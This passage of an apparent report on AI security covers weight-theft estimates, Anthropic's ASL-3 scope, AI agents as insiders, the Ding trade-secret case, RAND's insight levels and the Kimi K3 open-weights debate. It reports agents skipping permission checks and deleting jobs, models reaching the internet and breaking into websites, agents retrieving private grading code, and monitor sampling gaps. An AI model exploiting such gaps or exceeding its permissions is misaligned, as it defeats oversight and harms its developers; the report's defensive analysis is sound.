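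The larger model did much worse, losing 5 points at a fivefold reduction and 22 at elevenfold. At the mildest setting, the new method did no better than an existing one. This may be because the larger model's repair used only a twentieth as much text. If fivefold is the practical limit, the theft in the example above would take about six weeks instead of two.

The study's higher figures, of 100-fold and more, are extrapolations. Brown and colleagues found that the weights of a 70-billion-weight Llama model could shrink 160-fold and still closely match the originals, but they did not test whether the rebuilt model worked. They take the close match as a sign that bigger models are easier to compress. They did not compress any model near the size of a frontier model, and a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of whether a repaired copy could still manage long, difficult tasks.

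Brown and colleagues also estimated how long it would take to steal a model about the size of GPT-4. They assumed that the intruder can already read the weights on a server and has to hide them in its ordinary traffic to customers. If customers receive some text and an average of one image a day, the study's formula gives about 118 days without compression and under four days with 32-fold compression, on the assumptions most favorable to the thief. The study calls that much compression extreme. For a service that sends only text, the same formula gives more than 16 years without compression and about six months with it. The kind of data the servers are allowed to send therefore matters at least as much as how far the weights can be compressed. The formula also assumes that sending more data doesn't make the thief easier to catch, which the study lists as a limitation.

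Brown and colleagues tested three defenses that change the weights. Training a model to be harder to compress raised the thief's cost by only 3 to 10 percent. Another defense keeps rearranging the weights without changing the model's behavior, so pieces copied on different days don't fit together, but the researchers found a way to undo at least part of this. They preferred a hidden watermark that records where and when a copy was made. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and it survived further ordinary training, though they did not test it against someone trying to remove it.

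A watermark doesn't prevent theft, and the owner can read it only after getting hold of the stolen weights. It would help trace a copy that someone had posted online or sold, but would be much less useful against a state that kept its copy secret. Caps on outgoing data, which the study also recommends, still look like the better protection if companies set them with compressed weights in mind.

### Which attackers ASL-3 is meant to stop

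ASL-3 covers hacktivists, criminal and terrorist groups, corporate spies, and state hackers who use broad methods that don't single out Anthropic. It excludes states that target the company specifically and about ten other groups with comparable resources. The policy's reason is that testing should confirm that the model would not make these attackers much more dangerous. That argument is reasonable for weapons, since a state with a biological weapons program may learn little from Claude, but it doesn't address a state that wants the model for its economy, its army or its own AI research.

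Among employees, the standard covers only "basic" insider risk, which is the risk from people who have no access to the systems that process the weights and cannot request it. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it for a limited time. These labels depend on a person's permissions, not their skill or their nationality, which US export law considers.

Two-party authorization makes theft harder for employees who can reach the weights, but Anthropic doesn't claim that ASL-3 would stop those employees. RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop insiders, is more demanding on this point.

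Until May 2025 the policy expressly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic activated ASL-3 the same month. Anthropic calls the revision minor, but it meant the company no longer had to show that it could stop a disloyal employee with access to the weights. Admitting a gap may be more honest than claiming protection that doesn't exist, but a company that relaxes a standard just before having to meet it weakens the case for letting companies write their own standards.

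Anthropic runs its models partly on cloud providers' machines, so those companies' employees are a further difficulty. The LessWrong forum post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* argues that staff at companies such as Amazon and Google could reach the weights, and that the exclusion for state-backed attackers doesn't cover them. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against their own insiders and approval rules for access, but outsiders can't see how well those controls work.

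### The later policy and the August 2026 risk report

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 to separate what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It includes security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" only as a recommendation for the industry, covering models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons or that could automate AI research. For models that could automate research, the policy also recommends that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access should gain little ability to cause a catastrophe, and it extends the restrictions to the chief executive.

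Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own, because if careful developers stop to add protections, less careful ones will overtake them. This is a stronger argument against pausing development alone than against tightening security alone, because good security protects a company's weights whatever its rivals do. But strict security slows research, and it achieves less if a thief can get an equally good model from a competitor.

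Anthropic published its second risk report on August 14, 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, an appendix lists ten controls on the weights, including two-party approval, egress limits and approved software. Others make staff with privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour, or reject sensitive operations from unapproved locations. The public version withholds caveats on six of the ten controls and doesn't identify which six, so readers can't tell whether the egress limit is now low enough to matter. Sophisticated insiders and the most capable state hackers remained out of scope.

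Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to get harder. New data centers give attackers more places to target, and some are less secure than others. Models are also improving faster than defenses. And as the company makes it harder to misuse or distill its models through ordinary accounts, attackers have more reason to steal the weights instead.

The report also disclosed a failure involving contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few workers at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic learned of the misuse from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors did not obtain the model's weights. The controls on the weights may have worked,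 or they may not have been tested.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that in May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had done less on the corresponding physical security.

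In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 1, 2027. It also considers it plausible that its models could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, so the improvements could arrive after the models that most need them.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish

Developers' safety policies commonly cover weight security. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a 2025 comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found it in 11 of them. Rules on which employees may access the weights are a narrower part of that subject.

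OpenAI described its rules in a June 2024 post on the security of its research systems. More than one person must approve access to the storage that holds research weights, and the research network can send data only to destinations on an approved list. Unlike a cap on transfer speed, the list blocks unknown addresses but doesn't slow a thief who can use an approved one.

Google DeepMind's first safety framework, from May 2024, included a security level at which nobody outside the core research team could access raw weights by acting alone. Later versions refer to RAND's security levels instead. On paper, Anthropic's ASL-3 is somewhat stricter than SL2, the RAND level Google DeepMind recommends for models that could help with biological or chemical weapons, because ASL-3 covers threats from at least those employees who have no access to the weights.

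### AI agents as insiders

AI models, rather than employees, now do much of the work inside these companies. Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems, according to the August report quoted in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Staff also heavily use Mythos 5 and a somewhat stronger model that the company doesn't plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Many of these models work as agents, running programs and carrying out long tasks by themselves.

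The 2025 standard defined insiders as employees. By July 2026, Anthropic was planning to watch for "concerning behavior by insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a similar argument in October, The Next Web reported in *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*. He wants companies to treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or come under someone else's control, and to ensure that an authorized person can always stop it mid-task. In July 2026, by OpenAI's account, some of its agents had run commands on the company's research computers and retrieved private grading code.

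It makes sense to treat AI agents as insiders when controlling access, because they have legitimate permissions that they could misuse. Vetting and the threat of prosecution don't work on them. Two-party authorization relies on a physical key, which an agent can't use by itself, but an agent working in an employee's session may be able to reach whatever that employee can. Egress limits work better against agents than against people, because an agent can't carry a drive out of the building.

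A company can also record everything an agent does, which it could hardly do with its staff, but Anthropic's monitoring had gaps. According to rud.is's account of the August report, one automated monitor read all the extended reasoning from the company's common agent software. Another checked a quarter of the consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2 percent of other internal traffic in which models used tools. At the 0.2 percent rate, if the sampling is random, an agent could take about 350 separate actions before there was an even chance that the monitor had checked at least one.

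In one incident outside the monitoring, an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of these deleted many computing jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs had disappeared. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to check this against. The company has since added controls that would probably have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive machines.

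The August report argues that Anthropic would detect a model trying to copy itself out of the company and could limit the damage. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is unconvinced, citing an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and broke into real websites on three occasions. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review, after similar events at OpenAI. The case shows that Anthropic can miss what its models are doing for some time, but not that a model could move terabytes past an egress limit, which is slower and more visible than reaching a website.

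Anthropic aims to be close to keeping complete central records of its critical development work by January 1, 2027, with AI searching them for signs of trouble. That would close many of the gaps, but it would also make the company depend more on its own models. Claude already writes most of the code and helps review it, and the monitors described in August were earlier Claude models. Two-party authorization works because two people are unlikely to be dishonest, or to make the same mistake, at the same time. Two copies of one model, or two models with similar training, may well share a flaw, so a second model's approval is weaker protection than a second person's.

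## Theft of Google's AI code and the protection of know-how

Two-party approval and egress limits protect model weights, which are stored in a few places and take a long time to copy. But much of an AI company's know-how is in documents and code that ordinary engineers read every day. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, spent almost a year copying such documents to a personal account, and Google did not find out until 19 months after he began.

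### How Ding took the files

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for its AI data centers, including software that helps graphics processors (GPUs, the chips most AI companies use) run efficiently. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleges that he uploaded confidential files to his own Google Cloud account from May 21, 2022 to May 2, 2023. The department's earlier *Indictment* (2024) listed more than 500 files, and the count later rose to more than 1,000.

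Prosecutors sorted the trade secrets into seven categories. Three covered TPUs, the AI chips Google designs itself, two covered its GPU systems, and two covered a custom network card that moves data quickly between machines. The files explained how the chips worked and how Google's software joined thousands of them into one supercomputer. None of the categories included model weights, and most of the material was specifications and design documents rather than code a thief could run.

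Ding copied text from Google's files into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those. Google monitored and logged certain transfers out of its network, but this method helped him avoid immediate detection. The uploads left a record, which Google's investigators found when they searched for it.

A cap on outgoing data would not have stopped Ding. Prosecutors told the jury that he took more than 2,000 pages. If each page is a 100-kilobyte PDF, 2,000 pages total 200 megabytes, one ten-thousandth the size of a two-terabyte model. At 100 kilobytes a second, copying the model would take about 231 days, while copying Ding's files would take 33 minutes.

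Less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young technology company in Beijing, offered Ding a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 Ding had founded his own company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, and applied to a Chinese start-up program called MiraclePlus. He did not tell Google about either company. In November 2023 he sent a Zhisuan chat group a document that described experience with Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

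Google first questioned Ding in December 2023, after he uploaded more files while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work, and on December 8 he signed a statement that he had permanently deleted every copy. Google did not yet know about his earlier uploads. Ding then downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on December 26, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

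Around December 29, Google learned that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It locked his laptop, searched his past activity and found the uploads only after learning this. The FBI searched his home on January 6, the day before he was booked to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

Google had some controls that should have made this difficult. It automatically limited network access for staff traveling to China, and it had an alert for accounts that logged in from one place while their owner's badge was scanned in another. Ding uploaded files from China anyway. He also had a colleague scan his badge at his American office on three days that December. Security cameras recorded this, but Google did not review the footage until about December 29. The company had collected most of the evidence it needed but did not put it together until it heard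 about the conference.

According to the indictment, Google also restricted the files to employees whose work related to them. Ding was one of those employees, so the restriction did not stop him.

### The charges and the sentence

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 they increased these to seven, one for each category of trade secret, and added seven counts of economic espionage. To prove espionage, they had to show that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body acting for it. Each espionage count carries a maximum prison term of 15 years, compared with 10 for each theft count.

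A San Francisco jury convicted him on all 14 counts on January 29, 2026, after three hours of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The US Department of Justice called this the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions and upheld the other seven, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

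Chhabria found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were connected with the government, or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in the government, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The indictment's evidence on this point was a presentation citing Chinese AI policy, an application to a Shanghai talent program and a plan to sell services to state bodies. All of it dated from November and December 2023, after the charged thefts had ended in April.

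The judge also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The thief still went unnoticed for 19 months, so a trained spy could probably avoid detection for longer.

On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a small fine (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). A sentence this short may not deter an engineer who expects a start-up to make him rich. MLex reports in *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* that Ding is appealing.

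In October, the State Department sanctioned both Zhisuan and the company behind MiraclePlus, along with three related investment entities, according to VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The law it used covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, so the department did not need to show that Ding had meant to help Beijing. Americans may no longer make significant investments in the five entities.

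### What code is worth without the weights

Ding's files did not give Zhisuan a model. To profit from them, the company would have needed thousands of chips, engineers who could rebuild the system from its documentation, and either customers or a training run of its own. The TPU specifications would mainly help a company that can design a comparable chip and get it made. The software designs for coordinating GPUs would be useful to more companies, because many own GPUs and could adapt the designs.

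A thief who steals training code avoids research and failed experiments but still has to pay for training. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, which excluded earlier research and experiments. Outside analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. A rival with DeepSeek's code could have skipped much of the earlier research, but would still have needed the chips for the final run.

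Some code is useful without a large training run. A developer can cheaply improve a finished model by refining it further, or by giving it tools and a program that breaks long tasks into steps. A thief who stole the code for these methods could apply it to an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think these methods may deserve particular attention because a small group could use them to make such a model more capable.

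Someone who steals the weights without any code has a finished model but must write software to run it. This is harder if the developer fitted the model closely to its own machines. For example, Google trains and serves its Gemini models on TPUs, so a thief with only GPUs would have to replace much of the software and might at first run the model slowly and at high cost.

A thief who stole only a model's weights could run the model and adjust it with publicly available tools, but would have few of the developer's methods for building its successor, apart from what the weights reveal about the design. With the training code as well, the thief could start work on the next model.

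### How know-how leaks

RAND published its report on protecting algorithmic insights on July 20, 2026. The report extends RAND's earlier scale for model weights to the techniques and design knowledge behind them. It draws on a workshop and interviews with security and AI specialists.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors in nine categories. Four of the categories cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorized code, stealing passwords and keys, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five are attacks specific to AI, the use of human agents, surveillance and other indirect access to data, physical intrusion, and tampering with suppliers.

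Thirty-eight of the vectors come from RAND's earlier work on weights. Three of the six new ones are surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, and looking over someone's shoulder. Two others are former employees disclosing secrets and a spy drawing secrets out of someone in a friendly conversation. In the last, an attacker poisons a model's training data so that the model later copies secrets to somewhere the attacker can reach. RAND cites Ding's case, without naming him, as an example of the risk from former employees, although he took the files while he still worked at Google.

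Know-how is harder to protect than weights, mostly because it is kept in more places. A company can keep weights on servers and forbid copies on laptops, which removes many opportunities for theft, but it cannot confine a training method this way because researchers have to read the code, discuss it and try out changes. The same idea may end up in a chat log, a slide for executives, a draft conference paper and an abandoned branch of the code.

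Many leaks require no skilled attacker. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. Companies also publish secrets by mistake. RAND cites findings that in more than 11 percent of reported US data breaches, the organization itself unintentionally disclosed information, and that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, contain unprotected passwords or keys.

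Researchers may also not know which details are secret. Their field rewards open discussion, and a detail that seems routine to them may be what a rival is missing. The experts considered intelligence gathering through human sources the most serious threat, and software cannot stop researchers from revealing such details in conversation, for example at a conference.

An AI assistant that can search a company's whole codebase may also show engineers code they have no permission to open. In 2025, researchers demonstrated a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat that let attackers extract source code and keys from private projects.

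### RAND's insight security levels

The report sets out five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, meant to stop the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights. Each ISL adds measures to those of the matching level for weights. A company can aim for different levels, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how, if it thinks the weights are the more likely target.

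The main principle is compartmentalization, which means dividing work so that people see only the parts they need. The table shows how this and some other measures change from level to level.

| Level | How the company divides its knowledge | Other example measures |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No special division | Private AI systems for internal testing; software that detects intruders on key machines |
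| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive research only with people who need it | Exit procedures for departing staff; encrypted laptops; protection for whistleblowers |
| ISL3 | Named compartments, each with its own access list and confidentiality agreement | Limits on copying and screenshots; no removable drives; monitoring for unusual behavior |
| ISL4 | Encryption and the operating system keep compartments apart, even from privileged users | Two people present for the most sensitive insights; strict travel rules; no AI coding assistants hosted elsewhere |
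| ISL5 | Nobody works in more than one of the top compartments, and each compartment has separate suppliers | Security clearances or an equivalent; no remote work; living quarters on site |

A company might have one team cleaning training data, another designing the model and a third refining it after training. At ISL2, the teams avoid telling each other more than necessary. At ISL3, the company records who belongs to which compartment and monitors what passes between them. At ISL4, an administrator with wide powers over the data team's machines still cannot open the design team's files. If a foreign government plants an employee in one team, that employee should get only that team's part of the know-how.

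Compartments would probably have reduced Ding's theft without preventing it. He worked largely on software for GPUs, but the stolen files also covered TPUs and network cards. If Google had separated access to these three areas, he might have reached only two of the seven categories. ISL3, which restricts the clipboard, would also have made his copying method harder to use.

Dividing the work among compartments protects an idea less if it can be stated in a sentence, because anyone in the right compartment knows all of it. But it can still reduce the number of people who know the idea. If 1,000 people know it and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63 percent. If only 50 people know it, the chance is about 5 percent.

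A coding assistant with access to every compartment would undo much of the protection from compartmentalization. A company that relies on AI agents for most of its programming would have to divide the agents' access as strictly as its employees'.

### The case against compartments

AI research often advances when someone combines ideas from different areas, and dividing information into compartments makes this harder. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, RAND's experts on both sides of the debate generally accepted that security was needed and that strong security was expensive, but they disagreed about whether a given company's secrets were worth the disruption. Of the 20 workshop participants, only one was there as an expert in AI research and one as an expert in AI safety, so the people whose work would be disrupted most had little say.

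Safety work could suffer in particular. Someone investigating why a model deceives its users may need to see its training data, the behavior its training rewarded and the training code, which could be in three separate compartments. A company could give a few safety researchers access to all three, but spies would then have a strong reason to target those researchers. ISL5 would forbid this arrangement under its rule against working in more than one top compartment.

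Compartments can also keep employees from discovering wrongdoing. An engineer who sees one part of a project may not know that the whole is dangerous or illegal. An engineer who does find out faces further obstacles at ISL4, including reviews of publications and "canary traps", in which a company plants false details in documents to trace leaks. These traps can expose someone who talks to a journalist as easily as someone who talks to a foreign government. RAND includes whistleblower protection from ISL2 upward, which helps employees who already know enough to complain.

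RAND's main answer to concerns about burden is that its levels describe only what it would take to protect a given insight from a given attacker. Each company decides which insights deserve that protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect ISL1 and ISL2 to impose little burden, and compare ISL3 to what security-conscious defense contractors already do. They acknowledge that ISL4 and ISL5 would change how a company works and might require government help. They take no position on whether society is better off when insights spread, a question they call highly contested.

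This is a reasonable answer for commercial secrets, because the company pays for security and bears most of the loss from a leak. It is less satisfactory for whistleblowing, because management decides what goes into each compartment and the whistleblower may want to report management.

Employees who change jobs are a problem at any level. Google's employment agreement forbade Ding to keep documents after leaving, but researchers who leave still remember which experiments worked. RAND recommends confidentiality agreements, exit screening and clear explanations of what departing staff may not share, but acknowledges that many of them will not realize that what they know is secret. Rivals may also discover the same idea independently.

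Protecting know-how therefore mostly delays rivals, and the value of that delay depends on the insight, which may give an advantage for only weeks or for years. If better methods keep halving the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, a rival held eight months behind needs about twice as much computing power for the same result. That could justify access lists and exit interviews at most frontier companies, but only a much more valuable secret would justify living quarters on site.

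## Kimi K3 and the case for publishing weights

The controls described so far are based on the assumption that a model's weights should stay secret, but many companies and researchers think anyone should be able to download capable models. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is a good test of that view because it came closer to the best closed models than earlier open-weight models did. Moonshot began offering K3 through its website and apps on July 16, 2026, and published the weights on July 27. Moonshot's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), concedes that the model trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

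### What it takes to run K3

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, but Moonshot trained it to work with most of them stored at about four bits each instead of sixteen. Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the download is therefore only 1.56 terabytes. The license lets most people use the model freely, but a company that sells access to AI models and takes in more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot.

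Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more accelerators, the specialized chips that run AI models, for efficiency, though it can run on fewer. The weights alone would fit in the memory of 20 chips with 80 gigabytes each, or six of the newest chips with 288 gigabytes each, but running the model takes some additional memory. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued that models like K3 are not really free because running them at scale takes expensive hardware. Moonshot itself stopped accepting new subscribers three days after the launch because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

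K3 needs too much hardware to run on a laptop, but that keeps few people from using it. On the day Moonshot published the weights, Willison found seven companies already selling access to the model. A customer who wants more privacy can rent the chips. If a chip costs $3 an hour, 64 of them cost about $4,600 a day, which is too much for most hobbyists but not for a university or a criminal syndicate. Companies that rent out chips could check who their customers are, one of the few controls that still work after publication. These checks will become less effective as chips improve and as people distill K3 into smaller models.

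### The British and American assessment

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested K3's hacking ability before the weights came out. They published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23.

One test was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns credit for each stage it reaches. K3 scored 32 percent, and the previous best open-weight model at hacking, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 24 percent. K3 never reached the last stage, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

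The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In 10 attempts of up to 100 million tokens each, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack once, while the two strongest closed models did so six and seven times.

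One success in 10 attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent, so the average number of steps is better evidence of the difference between the models. But one success shows that K3 can succeed, and if the true rate is one in 10, seven independent attempts have a 52 percent chance of at least one success. Real networks should be harder to attack, because the simulated one had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a path for the attacker.

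The testers switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For someone with no way around the closed models' filters, K3 may therefore be the more useful tool, although it is less capable at hacking. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, conclude that the ability to break into a poorly defended company network without human help is no longer confined to a few closed models. The assessment covered only hacking, not whether K3 could help someone make a biological weapon.

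### The arguments for publication

On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organizations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. One of their main arguments is that open weights allow independent scrutiny. Anyone who downloads a model can examine its internals, retrain it and look for flaws without the developer's permission. Some of AISI's safety research depends on this access. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, said losing the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

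The signatories compare open weights to open-source software, whose users find and fix one another's bugs, but the comparison only partly holds. A programmer can read source code and correct a faulty line, but nobody can read a model's trillions of weights that way, and releasing a corrected version doesn't fix the faulty copies that people keep. A developer can also let researchers inspect a model without publishing it, although the developer then chooses the researchers.

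Publication also increases competition, because companies can build on a model without training their own. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost 28 cents, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. K3 offers a smaller saving, as most of the companies hosting it charged the same price as Moonshot, $15 per million output tokens.

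Privacy is a simpler benefit. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send patient records to the developer. Because K3 is so large, this benefit goes mainly to organizations that can afford the chips to run it. The rest have to trust a hosting company instead of Moonshot.

Finally, a supplier cannot take back a copy that a customer already holds. This argument became much more persuasive in June 2026, when Anthropic disabled its two strongest models worldwide after a US export order. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as one of several hedges for countries without their own frontier developer, but warn that these models are more exposed to politics than people assume. A country that has downloaded K3 can keep using it but has no way to make Moonshot publish a successor.

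### The arguments against

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses the same safeguards it would lose if the weights were stolen. Its filters and account bans no longer apply, and users can get past the trained refusals with further training or cleverly worded prompts, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*. Sometimes users need only repeat the request, as AISI's testers did a few times when DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of their hacking tasks.

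Publishing weights is also as irreversible as a leak, as the signatories of the July letter accept. This matters for ordinary faults as well as dangerous abilities. Moonshot warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are unclear, and everyone who runs a copy has to guard against this separately.

The two sides disagree most about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories say defenders need models as good as the attackers' to find and fix weaknesses. Dario Amodei, replying for Anthropic on July 27, thought wide access was at least as likely to help attackers more. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponize a virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defense takes years.

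The answer probably differs between hacking and biology. A programmer who finds a software flaw can send a fix to millions of machines in a day, though many owners are slow to install it. There is no comparable fix for a new biological virus. The signatories' case is therefore much stronger for hacking than for biology, but publishing the weights releases both abilities unless the developer has kept one of them out of the model.

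### Who signed the letters

The July letter was a response to reports that the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. The same week, nearly 200 startups sent President Trump a separate letter asking him not to cut off access to the open models they build on, according to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*.

OpenAI's position was unclear. On July 22, Axios reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic were warning officials about the risks of powerful open-weight models. OpenAI said it supported openness within a "coherent national framework", without explaining how this would work. Its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". Within days the company had signed the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Microsoft's copy lists more than 200 organizations, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon.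 Signing did not commit any of them to publishing their best models.

Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Amodei denied that the company had ever wanted a ban. He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but would hardly affect terrorists or hackers, who are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses. He wanted tighter limits on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He acknowledged that the tests would work only if China took part.

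Most of these companies had money at stake. Forlini (2026) notes in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, that companies such as the coding service Replit save money by using them, and that OpenAI may fear officials deciding which models companies can offer. Anthropic and OpenAI would gain from rules that burdened their free competitors. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate those competitors. These interests are a reason to check the companies' factual claims, but we can't tell from them whether the arguments are right.

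### What guarding closed weights achieves

If free models follow the best closed ones within months, it is fair to ask why a company should spend heavily on guarding its weights. The usual answer is that security preserves the company's lead for those months.

In July 2026, AISI estimated the gap between open and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. For each open model, it looked for an earlier closed model with similar results and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier on 70 short hacking tasks, and one released almost seven months earlier on The Last Ones. Open models released in the first nine months of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) estimated that the model matched GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, in overall ability. Neither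 estimate includes K3.

AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar models without safeguards. Four months is useful to a browser maker that can fix a flaw in a week, but much less so to a hospital that updates its machines once a year. If a criminal group stole a closed model on the day of its release, defenders would lose this time. Stealing it earlier would put the group further ahead.

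Models released a short time apart can also differ greatly in ability. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. K3 came out three months later and could not complete any ExploitBench attacks. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open models will make the same jumps.

Secrecy alone doesn't maintain the gap, because a rival can distill a closed model through an ordinary account. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones, though not past them. In October, Anthropic reported that distillers could extract 90 to 99 percent less of its models' reasoning after it added new defenses, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). If other developers don't do the same, distillers can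 turn to their models instead.

The gap between closed and open models is a reason to protect closed models strongly for a limited time. Once an open model can do everything dangerous that a closed one can, guarding the closed one prevents little misuse, and its owner can relax the protection unless it has commercial reasons to keep the model secret.

### US policy since the LLaMA leak

The American debate about open weights began largely with a leak. In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted the files on the message board 4chan, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops. Meta had tried to share the weights only with approved people, but there were many of them, and one careless or dishonest recipient was enough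 to make the weights public.

In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden asked the Commerce Department to study open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reported in July 2024 that there was too little evidence either to justify restricting them or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence, decide what level of risk would call for action, and be ready to act. The NTIA judged open weights by their marginal risk, meaning what they add to the harm people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools.

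The K3 assessment is the kind of evidence NTIA asked for, but it also exposes a weakness in the plan. The government can learn from monitoring that a foreign model has become dangerous, but it can't use monitoring to prevent the model's release. Moonshot had already promised to publish K3's weights, and American officials had no authority to stop a company in Beijing.

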